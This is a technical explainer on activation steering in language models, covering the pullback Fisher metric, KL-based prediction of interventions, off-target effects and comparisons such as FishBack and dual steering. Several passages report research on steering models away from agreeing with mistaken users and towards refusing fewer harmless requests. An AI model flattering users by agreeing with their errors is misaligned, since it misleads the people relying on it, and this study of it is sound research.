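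### Why the prediction does not depend on coordinates

The coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. If h were multiplied by any invertible matrix M, and M⁻¹ were built into every later computation that uses h, the model would give the same outputs. A step dh would become M dh, which generally has a different length. The Jacobian J would become J M⁻¹, so the product J dh would stay the same, and so would the predicted size of the intervention.

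In the two-coordinate case, suppose M multiplies the first coordinate by 10. The step (0.1, 0) becomes (1, 0), which has the same length as (0, 1). G becomes diag(0.04, 0.01), and the predicted effects of the two steps are still 0.02 and 0.005.

As Picozzi notes, every Riemannian metric, not just the Fisher metric, transforms consistently when coordinates change, and the reason to prefer the Fisher metric is Chentsov's theorem.

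The change of coordinates also shows why a probe is not itself a steering vector. A probe with weights q gives an activation h the score q · h. When the step (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) in the new coordinates, the weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to keep the score the same. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* calls adding a probe's weights directly to an activation a "type mismatch". Multiplying q by the inverse of G turns the weights into the step that changes the score by a given amount with the lowest predicted KL divergence.

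### Directions that cost nothing, and damping

G usually has no usable inverse, because steps in some directions change the output distribution little or not at all. The rescaling after the last layer discards the length of the residual stream, so a step that only stretches the final residual stream has no effect on the output. F is also close to zero when the model gives one token almost all the probability, because changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens add little variance.

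Wang and colleagues show that normalisation inside the layers adds no further zero eigenvalues, because the residual stream also carries h past each layer unchanged. Most of the directions with almost no predicted effect therefore have very small eigenvalues rather than zero ones. (An eigenvalue of G is twice the predicted effect of a step of length 1 along the corresponding eigenvector.) The prediction applies only to small steps and to the next token at that position. The altered activation can still affect later tokens through attention.

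Predicting how much a given step will change the output distribution only requires multiplying by G, so very small eigenvalues cause no trouble. Using G to choose a step requires its inverse, which turns a very small eigenvalue into a very large movement. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces G with G + αR, where R is a reference metric and α sets its strength. R is almost always the identity matrix, so damping penalizes Euclidean length and makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again.

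In the two-coordinate case, rescaling one coordinate changes the damped steering direction, even though the model is the same. Let q = (1, 1), so that both coordinates raise the target score equally. Without damping, the step is proportional to (0.25, 100). Picozzi typically sets α to a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue. Here that makes α = 0.04 and changes the step to (0.25, 20). After the first coordinate has been multiplied by 10, the same rule gives α = 0.0004, and the step is (0.25, 96) when converted back to the original coordinates.

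Picozzi tested this on the final activations of Pythia-410M, a small open model, with 12 prompts and a series of increasingly uneven changes of coordinates. He recovered the original step to about twelve decimal places when he transformed R along with the activations. Resetting R to the identity in the new coordinates gave a median relative error of 1.23, so the error was typically larger than the step itself. He therefore treats the reference metric as a modelling choice that the theory does not determine.

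Wang and colleagues instead set α to the median positive eigenvalue. This makes the method insensitive to multiplying all activations by one number, but not to stretching some coordinates more than others. The damping is also strong. It at least halves the movement along the half of the axes with the smaller eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, but the bound is informative only if α is much smaller than the smallest positive eigenvalue, and the median cannot be.

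### How uneven G is in real models

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model whose activations have 768 entries, and approximately for two models with about 8 billion parameters. They summarise G by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the predicted change in the model's output. The effective rank ranges from 1, if only one direction matters, to the number of entries in an activation, if all directions matter equally.

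| Model | Layer | Median effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% |

They also measured how far G is from the closest multiple of the identity, the matrix implied by a Euclidean measure. On GPT-2 Small, the relative deviation was over 97% at every layer they examined. This figure is less extreme than it sounds, and the effective rank is more informative, because a matrix with equal eigenvalues in a tenth of its directions and zeros in the rest would already deviate by 95%.

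The values for the two larger models probably overstate the concentration. The researchers calculated them within the 50 leading directions, so they could not have exceeded 50. They also used unusual contexts, keeping only positions where the three most likely tokens were all forms of the verbs they were studying and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. When so few tokens are plausible, F has few directions with appreciable variance.

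Picozzi found a milder imbalance in F on ordinary text, with the five leading directions carrying 55% of the total in six models. He attributes the imbalance largely to a few tokens having most of the probability. After standardising the unembedding matrix, he ranked tokens by p_i |w_i − w̄|², a token's probability times the squared distance between its unembedding vector and the average one. The ranked values predicted the eigenvalues of F in nine models, with typical errors of 15% to 23% over ranks 8 to 32.

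The layers between the steered layer and the output can add to the imbalance because each stretches some directions more than others. In all three models Wang and colleagues studied, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest was greater at the earliest layer they measured than at the latest.

This explains why random steering vectors are weak. If G had equal eigenvalues in 4 directions out of 4,096 and zeros elsewhere, vᵀGv for a random step v would be, on average, about a thousandth of its value for a step of the same length within those four directions. This ratio matches the largest differences between directions that *Features that Make a Difference* found.

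However, the imbalance depends on the coordinates used. In the two-coordinate case, multiplying the first coordinate by 10 reduced the ratio of the eigenvalues from 400 to 4. The measurements are still relevant to steering because they use the model's own coordinates, in which researchers also add vectors and measure norms.

### How well the formula predicts

Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and he perturbed the activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each. The predictions had no adjustable scale. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

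The perturbations were deliberately small, so the formula should be accurate if the derivatives are right. The test therefore mainly confirms that the calculation works on real models, including non-transformers. Even so, the measured divergence was 22% higher than predicted in one case.

Picozzi also tested the prediction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors, or features, from a large dictionary. He removed one active feature at a time from layer 12 of Pythia-410M, 303 times, and used ½ dhᵀ G dh to predict the effect of each removal beforehand. This test was more demanding because each feature's strength determined the size of the step, so he could not keep the steps small. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for feature strength.

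The formula therefore ranks these edits almost perfectly, although the rank correlation would be just as high if every prediction were half the true value. The simpler measure, how strongly each feature is active, also does well here, and a researcher who only wants to know which features matter most for the output could learn a good deal from it.

### Where the formula fails

The step is larger in the film example, where steering halves the probability of "good", leaves "fine" unchanged and quadruples "awful". These changes correspond to logit changes of −0.693, 0 and 1.386. Their variance under p is 0.404, so the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.202, below the exact value of 0.277. For the reverse change, from q back to p, it predicts 0.396, above the exact value of 0.347.

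Picozzi derives the next term in the expansion, which has two parts. The first is a sixth of the third central moment of the logit changes, which measures how lopsided they are. In the film example, this adds 0.071 and brings the prediction to 0.272. The second comes from the curvature of the layers between the steered layer and the output, so it disappears if steering acts on z directly. In a small test with four prompts on Pythia-410M, including the curvature part made the estimate of the third-order term about twenty times more accurate. So at earlier layers, most of the third-order error comes from the network rather than the softmax.

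Prediction errors can matter even for fairly gentle steering. Picozzi used G to predict how much more a plain gradient step would change the output than a step corrected by G, when both have the same target effect. The corrected step's measured advantage was 92% of the predicted one for the smallest interventions, 86% for those three times as large and 76% for those ten times as large. This percentage fell as the interventions grew in each of the 11 models.

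Wang and colleagues derive a critical radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate. Suppose that the smallest relevant eigenvalue of G is m, and that the error in the predicted KL divergence is at most C times the cube of the step's length. The error is then at most a fraction η of the prediction as long as

|dh| ≤ η m / (2C)

This is a worst-case guarantee, so the radius depends on the direction in which G predicts the smallest KL for a given step length. When G varies greatly between directions, the radius can be far too small to be useful. In a synthetic model that allowed exact computation, steps had median lengths of 82 to 1,183 times the critical radius, yet the directions calculated from G were still almost identical to the best possible ones, with median cosines of at least 0.997. G can therefore remain a good guide to direction well beyond the range where its KL values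 are guaranteed.

The formula predicts impossible values when steering is strong enough, because it makes KL divergence grow with the square of the coefficient. If it predicts a KL divergence of 0.05 for a vector, it predicts 5 at ten times the coefficient. That implies a Hellinger distance of 1.1, but the maximum is 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that real outputs level off. The very long vectors that Shih and colleagues needed may lie well outside the range where the formula works.

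### Computing the prediction without building G

For a model with 4,096 entries per activation, computing J in full takes thousands of passes through the later layers, and the result holds for only one context. Predicting the size of an intervention and choosing steps require only the product of G with particular vectors, not the full matrix.

To compute Gv, Wang and colleagues first run the remaining layers from h + εv and h − εv, with ε = 0.0001, and divide the difference between the results by 2ε to get Jv. They then multiply Jv by F, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens. Finally, they multiply the result by Jᵀ with a backward pass, like those used in training.

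They find the leading directions of G by applying this procedure to 70 random vectors, then to 70 vectors that span the results, and keeping 50 directions. They estimate that this takes about as much compute as 280 forward passes through the remaining layers.

Picozzi's exact version uses the full vocabulary. It finds the damped step by conjugate gradients, which solves linear equations using only repeated multiplication. When α is a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, the method reaches an accuracy of one in a million in at most 85 iterations, however wide the model is.

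Wang and colleagues argue that 1,000 tokens carry almost all of F, but their contexts had few plausible next tokens. In the texts that Picozzi used to study the eigenvalues of F, the 512 most likely tokens held 90% of the probability on average, and in 94% of contexts the top 1,024 held less than 99%. A shortened vocabulary also leaves out the rare tokens to which forward KL can be most sensitive.

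The computed step also depends on numerical precision. Picozzi solved for it in 32-bit arithmetic because G is so uneven. When he used bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running language models, the resulting directions had cosines of only 0.06 to 0.54 with the 32-bit ones, ignoring sign.

### When a prediction is worth making

Running the steered model is a simpler way to test a single intervention. One pass through the remaining layers gives q, and from it the exact value of every distance. Wang and colleagues' method takes two such passes just to find J dh, and its prediction is only approximate.

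Predicting the size of an intervention is worthwhile when there are many candidate vectors. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and running the model once for each would take far longer than estimating the sizes. Once a researcher has the 50 leading directions of G for a context, each estimate takes only 50 dot products. The estimate leaves out the other directions, so it tends to be too low, particularly for vectors that lie mostly outside those 50.

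If Ḡ is the average of G over a set of prompts, then ½ dhᵀ Ḡ dh predicts the average KL divergence that one fixed vector dh will cause on them. Picozzi uses such an average to design steering vectors that change the model's output on a chosen set of prompts as little as possible.

A researcher can then run the model with the few most promising candidates and measure the exact distances. Predicted size alone is not enough to choose these candidates, because G measures the intended change in the output along with all other changes, so the vectors with the smallest predicted size hardly affect the output at all.

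## How can the intended effect be separated from the side effects?

Both the intended effect of steering and its side effects increase any distance between p and q. If the aim is to make a model write about women instead of men, moving probability from "father" to "mother" is the intended effect, and moving it from "father" to "friend" is a side effect. KL divergence and the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances count both. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* separates the intended effect from the side effects for concepts that appear as pairs of tokens.

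### The concept and everything else

The method needs a list of counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of tokens that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother" or "run" and "runs". All other tokens are neutral. Two smaller distributions then describe the output. The concept distribution, P^W, is the split between the two sides of the concept, such as male and female. The off-target distribution, P^Z, merges each pair into a single outcome and keeps every neutral token separate. Below, p^W and p^Z are these distributions before steering, and q^W and q^Z are the ones after.

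Suppose that four tokens can come next, and that steering towards female words has this effect:

| | father | mother | friend | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, p | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After, q | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The concept distribution, over "father" and "mother", goes from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.25, 0.75), so "mother" becomes three times as likely as "father". The off-target distribution, over the pair as a whole, "friend" and "the", goes from (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.20, 0.64, 0.16). The pair's total probability falls by 0.30, and the probability of "mother" falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

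With several pairs, a single concept distribution describes them all exactly only if every pair is split in the same proportion. If "father" is 1.5 times as likely as "mother", then "brother" must be 1.5 times as likely as "sister". The paper calls a token distribution with this property concept-factorisable. The probability of a paired token is then a product, such as p(mother) = p^W(female) × p^Z(father or mother).

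### How forward KL divides

The logarithm in KL turns this product into a sum. For a token in a pair,

ln(p/q) = ln(p^W/q^W) + ln(p^Z/q^Z)

and for a neutral token only the second term appears. Averaging the second term over all tokens, with weights p, gives the KL divergence of P^Z. The first term appears only for the pairs. If m is the total probability of the pairs before steering, it contributes m times the KL divergence of P^W:

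KL(p||q) = m KL(p^W||q^W) + KL(p^Z||q^Z)

In the example, the total divergence is 0.5 × 0.274 + 0.223 = 0.360, of which the intended change accounts for 38% and off-target change for 62%.

The weight m depends only on the unsteered model, so if two interventions on the same prompt reach the same concept distribution, their concept terms are identical and any difference in total KL is a difference in off-target KL. The paper uses this fact to prove that its method, dual steering, causes the least off-target KL for a given change in the concept if the distributions are factorisable and a linear probe captures the concept exactly.

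### How the Hellinger distance divides

The Bhattacharyya coefficient adds up √(pq), which for a paired token is √(p^W q^W) × √(p^Z q^Z). Summing over the two members of a pair gives √(p^Z q^Z) times the overlap of the concept distributions, and that overlap is 1 − d_H²(p^W, q^W). Adding the neutral tokens and subtracting the total from 1 gives

d_H²(p, q) = d_H²(p^Z, q^Z) + w d_H²(p^W, q^W)

where w is the sum of √(p^Z q^Z) over the pairs. In the example this is 0.0513 + 0.316 × 0.0650 = 0.0719, so off-target change makes up 71% of the squared distance.

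The weight w also depends on the steered model. When the pairs lose probability, w shrinks, and the intended change adds less to the total distance. The effect is stronger with reverse KL, which weights the concept term by the probability of the pairs after steering. An intervention can therefore lower its total distance by taking probability away from the pairs.

Suppose steering must make "mother" 99 times as likely as "father", starting from the same p. A clean intervention keeps the pair's total probability at 0.5. A leaky one reduces it to a third, and the lost probability goes to "friend" and "the" in proportion to their probabilities under p.

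| | Clean, total | Leaky, total | Leaky, off-target part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.047 | 1.106 | 0.059 |
| Reverse KL | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.057 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.383 | 0.366 | 0.120 |

Only forward KL gives the clean intervention the lower total. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* uses the reverse-KL split to explain why adding a plain vector often shifts probability to unrelated tokens.

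*A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) covers measures that split in this way for any grouping of the outcomes, with weights taken only from the first distribution. It proves that forward KL is the only such measure, up to a constant factor, that is also zero for identical distributions, does not depend on the order of the outcomes and meets a mild regularity condition. The paper also gives the corresponding rule for a wider family of measures. This family includes twice the squared Hellinger distance, for which the weights are the square roots found above.

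The squared Fisher-Rao distance cannot be split exactly in this way. For small steps it is close to 2 KL, so its parts approximately add up to the total. In the four-token example, the off-target part plus m times the concept part is 0.677, while the true squared distance is 0.582.

A researcher can still use the Hellinger or Fisher-Rao distance to measure side effects. The last column of the table shows that all three measures detect the leak when applied to P^Z alone. The researcher should merge the pairs before computing the distance, because subtracting an allowance for the intended change from the total works cleanly only for forward KL.

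### When the pairs disagree

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* acknowledges that real distributions may not be concept-factorisable. Wang and colleagues prove that a distribution is concept-factorisable exactly when the odds within every pair are the same. They also show that a distribution can meet this condition before steering but violate it as soon as the activation moves.

Leinster's general rule still applies in that case, with a separate concept term for each pair:

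KL(p||q) = KL(p^Z||q^Z) + Σ_i p^Z(i) KL_i

Here KL_i is the divergence between the splits within pair i before and after steering. Using one number for the concept fails because it can miss changes within pairs. Suppose "father", "mother", "brother" and "sister" each have a probability of 0.25, and steering changes these to 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35. The overall probability of a female word is still 0.5, and so is the total probability of each pair. The target effect and the off-target KL are therefore both zero, although the total KL is 0.087 and the model has become more likely to mention fathers and sisters.

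A researcher can catch such cases by computing the sum over pairs directly. If two methods reach the same overall concept probability but have different sums, they changed the concept differently.

### Two definitions of off-target KL

Wang and colleagues use the same token pairs but measure side effects differently. They discard the paired tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions. In the four-token example, "friend" and "the" have rescaled probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 both before and after steering. The off-target KL is therefore 0, although 0.30 of the probability has moved from the paired tokens to these two. If the off-target change is computed from P^Z instead, the KL divergence is 0.223, the Hellinger distance is 0.227 and the Fisher-Rao distance is 0.644.

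Wang and colleagues derive the relationship between the two definitions:

KL(p^Z||q^Z) = KL_mass + m KL_pairs + (1 − m) KL_rest

KL_mass compares the total probability of the pairs before and after steering, so it responds when probability moves out of the pairs. KL_pairs compares how that total is shared among the pairs, so it would respond if steering "run" towards "runs" also made "eats" more likely. KL_rest is the reported quantity.

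They argue that KL_rest is the largest component when the paired tokens have a small share of the probability, and say this holds in all their tests. But they chose contexts in which the pairs held at least 0.7 of the probability, so KL_rest had a weight of at most 0.3 in the full off-target divergence. Their results therefore show how well a method preserves the proportions among neutral tokens, but not how much probability it shifts from the pairs to those tokens.

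Rescaling can also exaggerate a side effect. Suppose the pairs have a total probability of 0.98 before and after steering, and two neutral tokens go from 0.01 each to 0.018 and 0.002. KL_rest is 0.511, which looks severe, but P^Z is 0.010 because the two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.02. The larger figure would matter to someone who cares about those two tokens, for example because one of them begins a warning.

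*The Information Geometry of Softmax* reports two other measures besides the KL divergence of P^Z. One is the total probability of the pairs, which should stay constant but falls from 0.50 to 0.20 in the example. This measure alone would reveal the leak that KL_rest misses, and it requires almost no computation.

The other is a weighted change in rank:

Σ_z p^Z(z) |1/rank_after(z) − 1/rank_before(z)|

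The inverse ranks make changes near the top of the list count most. In the example, the pair drops from first to second and "friend" rises from second to first, so the measure is 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.45. Rank changes matter when a system always chooses the most likely token, but they are a poor measure of how much probability moved. If two outcomes swap probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, the rank measure is 0.405, but the KL divergence is only 0.0002.

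All these measures depend on the list of pairs. The researchers built their verb list, which has over 300 entries, with the help of a language model. If a verb is missing, its forms count as neutral, so a correct change from "waltz" to "waltzes" would be counted as a side effect. The researchers judge that omitting rare tokens does little harm to their results. Merging tokens into one outcome can also hide changes. In their English-to-French test, "buy" and "purchase" are merged because both correspond to "acheter", so a shift from one to the other goes unrecorded.

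### Comparing methods at the same target effect

A low off-target distance means little until we know the size of the intended effect, because a steering vector with a coefficient of zero has no side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which introduces the SteerScope evaluation suite, found that target effects and side effects generally increase together as steering gets stronger. Comparing the side effects of two methods at arbitrary strengths therefore tends to favour the weaker intervention.

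The side effects of two steering methods should be compared at the same concept probability. Suppose method A raises the concept probability to 0.9 with an off-target KL of 0.10, and method B raises it to 0.6 with an off-target KL of 0.04. If A is weakened until it also gives a concept probability of 0.6, and its off-target KL is then only 0.02, A is better than B at the one level where they can be compared.

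A matched comparison measures each method's side effects at the same concept probability. Wang and colleagues steer each context towards concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They calibrate the step size separately for each method, raise the concept probability over 30 steps, and find the two steps on either side of each target. They then bisect between the activations at those two steps until they reach the target, and compute the off-target KL there.

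For each context, they divide the first method's off-target KL by the second's. They analyse the logarithms of these ratios because a ratio lies between 0 and 1 when the first method has the lower KL but can be arbitrarily large when the second does. An earlier version of their analysis used raw ratios and produced significant results that disappeared when they switched to logarithms.

A matched comparison can only include cases in which both methods reach the target. In GPT-2 Small at layer 3, Wang and colleagues' own method reached every target, CAA reached 66.7% of them, and ActAdd, an earlier method that derives its vector from contrasting prompts, reached 12.7%. The comparison with ActAdd at that layer therefore uses only the few cases that suited ActAdd, which probably makes it look better than it is. Papers that report side effects should also report how often each method reached the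 target.

Plotting side effects against the target effect lets us compare steering methods without choosing particular levels of the target effect. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* does this for all three of its off-target measures, up to a concept probability of 0.9999. Such a plot also shows whether one method has smaller side effects when steering is mild and another when it is strong.

Matching can change the overall conclusion. SteerScope compares methods by the trade-off between target effect and a combined score for damage to language quality, task performance, safety and reliability. Some steering methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks, but in both models tested, none of them had a larger target effect than prompting without more side effects. The combined score depends on how SteerScope weights its components, so this finding holds for the default weights.

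### Holding the side effects fixed instead

The reverse design holds the off-target change constant and compares target effects. Luo and colleagues use it to test whether a steering vector's effect is specific to its concept. They compare the vector with other directions that produce the same average KL divergence over 16 tokens on neutral prompts.

The quadratic approximation shows what this matching achieves. If Ḡ is the average pullback metric on the neutral prompts, adding cv causes an average KL divergence of κ ≈ ½c² vᵀḠv. Solving for c and multiplying by the slope of a behaviour score s along v gives

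Δs ≈ √(2κ) (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀḠv)

With κ fixed, the effect depends on how strongly v points towards the behaviour relative to its cost on neutral prompts.

Luo and colleagues applied this to a CAA vector that discourages Qwen3-14B from agreeing with mistaken users. Their score was the difference between the logits of two answers. The vector changed the score by 4.23, and reversing the vector changed it by −3.90. The 320 random directions with the same off-target KL changed the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the vector's effect.

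The formula does not predict that average, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite and effects proportional to v · ∇s should cancel. The remaining 1.12 must come from higher-order effects, which suggests that disturbing this model in almost any direction made it somewhat less agreeable. Part of an apparently successful steering result can therefore be the model's general response to being disturbed.

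Raj's finding that KL-matched random directions have almost no effect is compatible with this result. He calibrated his controls on 48 prompts from the other six behaviours in his study, and steered every behaviour both up and down. If disruption always pushes a score the same way, it adds to the measured effect when steering one way and subtracts from it when steering the other, so it largely cancels out in his average.

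Luo and colleagues also built stricter controls from the same training pairs as the real CAA vector, reversing the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. This was meant to remove the concept while keeping everything else about the construction, but it often failed, as 25.3% of the resulting directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. Across all the controls, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 produced 73% of the real vector's effect on average. The real vector clearly works better than an unrelated direction, but many moderately similar directions would work nearly as well. This evidence comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

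### Behaviours that have no token pairs

The pair method works for verb endings and gendered nouns because a single token expresses the concept. No single token expresses honesty, caution or flattery. An honest answer and a dishonest one may both begin with "The" and may differ only several sentences later. A list of pairs therefore can't define P^W or P^Z for these concepts, so the exact splits above can't be computed.

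Pairing can fail even for concrete concepts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* also steers an image-matching model from dogs to cats. A picture of a dog and a bicycle pairs with one of a cat and a bicycle, but a picture of a dog and a cat has no counterpart, so the researchers treat it as neutral.

Side effects can also be measured by scoring many behaviours separately. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and used a judge model to rate their answers for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting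 harmful intent affected 9.

These results also show that off-target change is not necessarily damage. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, which many users would welcome, though they might not welcome the loss of thoroughness when it was steered towards disclosing uncertainty. Across the three models, a single pattern, in which models became more elaborate or more terse overall, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. If someone steers a model to be concise and its explanations become shallower, it is debatable whether the shallowness is a side effect or part of what they asked for. A distance can't settle this because it has no sign and doesn't identify which behaviour changed.

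*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) instead divides what steering should preserve into three groups. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity covers behaviours related to the target, and robustness specificity covers those related behaviours when the inputs differ from the usual ones. Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and to stay closer to a source text. The interventions mostly preserved general and control specificity but consistently failed to preserve robustness specificity. An average over ordinary prompts could miss that failure entirely.

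The usual substitute for token pairs is to measure distance on prompts where the intervention should change nothing, as Luo et al. and Raj do. Any change on those prompts is a side effect by definition, so it doesn't need to be separated from the intended effect. Forward KL therefore loses the advantage it has when the two are mixed, and the bounded Hellinger distance is at least as suitable. This approach assumes that such prompts exist. A vector that makes a model more formal, for example, should affect nearly every answer, so a large distance on a cooking question could mean that the vector is working.

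Neutral prompts also can't reveal side effects that occur only where the target behaviour does. Luo and colleagues tested for these with 64 science facts, pairing each with a user who states the wrong answer and a user who states the right one. They steered two models with vectors meant to discourage agreement with mistaken users, and scored the answers in two ways. Steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, which suggests that the vectors made the models contradict people rather than correct errors. The researchers had set the strength of these vectors by their KL divergence on neutral prompts, which didn't reveal the problem.

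## Does steering by this geometry reduce side effects?

The pullback metric G predicts how much a small step will change the output. Researchers can also use it to find the step that changes the target by a set amount while changing the output as little as possible. If G measures disturbance well, steps found this way should have smaller side effects than ordinary steering vectors. Three studies from 2026 tested this. Side effects shrank in most of their tests, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold.

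### The cheapest step for a given change

Let q here denote the gradient of the target score at the steered layer, not the steered distribution. A small step dh then changes the score by about qᵀdh. If a probe with weights β reads the score from the final representation, then q = Jᵀβ. The task is to minimise the predicted KL divergence, ½ dhᵀG dh, while keeping qᵀdh equal to a chosen amount ρ.

At the best step, no small adjustment that preserves the score can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, G dh, must therefore be parallel to q, which gives

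dh = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), with a cost of ρ² / (2 qᵀG⁻¹q)

Plain gradient steering moves along q itself. That is the cheapest step only when G⁻¹q happens to be parallel to q, for example when G is a multiple of the identity. In the earlier two-coordinate case, with G = diag(4, 0.01) and q = (1, 1), the difference is large:

| Direction | Step for ρ = 1 | Length | Predicted KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along q | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.501 |
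| Along G⁻¹q | (0.0025, 0.9975) | 1.00 | 0.0050 |

The step along G⁻¹q is 41% longer, but its predicted effect on the output is a hundred times smaller, because it moves almost entirely along the coordinate that barely affects the output.

This example shows the largest reduction possible for its eigenvalues. Picozzi proves that if the eigenvalues of G lie between m and M, the ratio of the two methods' side effects can't exceed (M + m)²/(4Mm). The vector q = (1, 1) reaches that limit because it is spread equally over the two axes. With q = (1, 0), the two methods would take the same step, so there would be no reduction. A large reduction therefore depends both on how uneven G is and on how q is spread across the directions with large and small eigenvalues.

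Wang and colleagues show that if a step reaches the same score as the best step but differs from it by e, its side effect is larger by ½ eᵀG e. The step (0.1, 0.9), for example, has a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the best step but almost five times the side effect. A much larger error might add almost nothing if it lies in a direction to which G gives little weight. Cosine similarity to the optimal direction is therefore a poor guide to how well a steering vector will perform.

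### Dual steering at the last layer

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* applies this idea to the final representation z, where G equals F because no layers follow it. Its method, dual steering, takes many small steps proportional to F⁻¹β. The name refers to a second set of coordinates for the same output distribution, the average unembedding vector w̄. Since F is the derivative of w̄ with respect to z, each step moves w̄ in the direction of the probe β, whereas plain steering moves z in that direction.

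At this layer the result is exact for large changes too. Among all representations with a given probe score, the one with the smallest forward KL divergence from the starting point has a w̄ that differs from the original by a multiple of β. This is because the derivative of the divergence with respect to the endpoint is the change in w̄, and at the minimum this change must be orthogonal to every direction that leaves the probe score unchanged.

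The further guarantee that dual steering minimises off-target KL assumes that the concept probability depends only on the probe score. The researchers checked this by comparing steered representations with those of ordinary text. At the same probe score, dual steering typically produced a lower concept probability than ordinary text, so the assumption does not strictly hold.

The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to captions. In Gemma, the researchers changed verb forms or switched from English to French. In MetaCLIP-2, they changed colours, shapes, animals or other objects. They computed each probe as a difference of means and steered along both the plain and dual paths. Dual steering generally did better on all three off-target measures described earlier.

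Two examples show where plain steering goes wrong. One Gemma prompt ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through steering towards third-person verbs, plain steering gave a lot of probability to "to", whereas dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain steering of "a photo of one cat" towards dogs made a picture of both animals the best match partway through.

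Plain steering also kept off-target KL low for several concepts when the steering vector was the difference between two average values of z. In those cases the pairs' total probability stayed roughly constant, although other outcomes still changed rank. This exception matters for CAA, which builds its vectors in much the same way from activations at an earlier layer. A difference between two activations is already a step in activation space, so the "type mismatch" objection, which applies to adding a probe or a gradient, is weaker against CAA.

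Dual steering has its own problem when the model is nearly certain. w̄ is an average of unembedding vectors, so it can't move outside the region they span. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", F contains no variation between "father" and "mother", and F⁻¹β is undefined. Damping makes a step possible, but the step begins by spreading probability over more tokens, which itself changes the output.

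### FishBack at earlier layers

Most steering happens well before the last layer, and at those earlier layers the calculation needs the full pullback metric. Wang and colleagues tested their method, FishBack, on three verb changes: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered GPT-2 Small at four layers, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B at three each. They used 50 contexts for each verb change and layer, or 100 for Qwen. FishBack takes 30 steps and updates its direction after each one. On GPT-2 Small it recalculates G in full, while on the larger models it calculates J only once.

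The researchers compared FishBack with CAA, ActAdd and three other methods: inference-time intervention (ITI), which uses probes; ReFT, which trains a small intervention; and Representation Surgery, which fits a linear transformation with a shift. For each method, the table gives the median ratio of its off-target KL to FishBack's at the same concept probability, then the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower. It excludes the deepest layer tested in each of the larger models.

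| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (68.7%) | 2.22 (69.0%) | 1.77 (71.3%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (93.9%) | 3.50 (84.5%) | 2.93 (85.0%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80.1%) | 3.08 (77.9%) | 3.61 (87.6%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87.2%) | 2.20 (71.1%) | 1.93 (70.3%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81.0%) | 2.75 (76.6%) | 2.11 (74.5%) |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 (80.1%) | 1.79 (70.3%) | 2.45 (86.7%) |
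| Best of the five methods in each case | 1.25 (63.5%) | 1.64 (64.3%) | 1.49 (66.9%) |

FishBack has the lower median in every comparison, but its advantage over CAA is modest, and CAA had smaller side effects in about 30% of cases in each model. The last row compares FishBack with whichever of the five methods did best in each case. Getting the best result each time requires trying several vectors and measuring the divergence of each, but someone who did this would beat FishBack about a third of the time.

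The cleanest test of the geometry is to replace G with the identity and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. In this test, the gain from the metric alone is 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen. The Qwen figure comes from a narrower set of cases, because the identity version reached only 23% to 36% of its targets on that model, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack.

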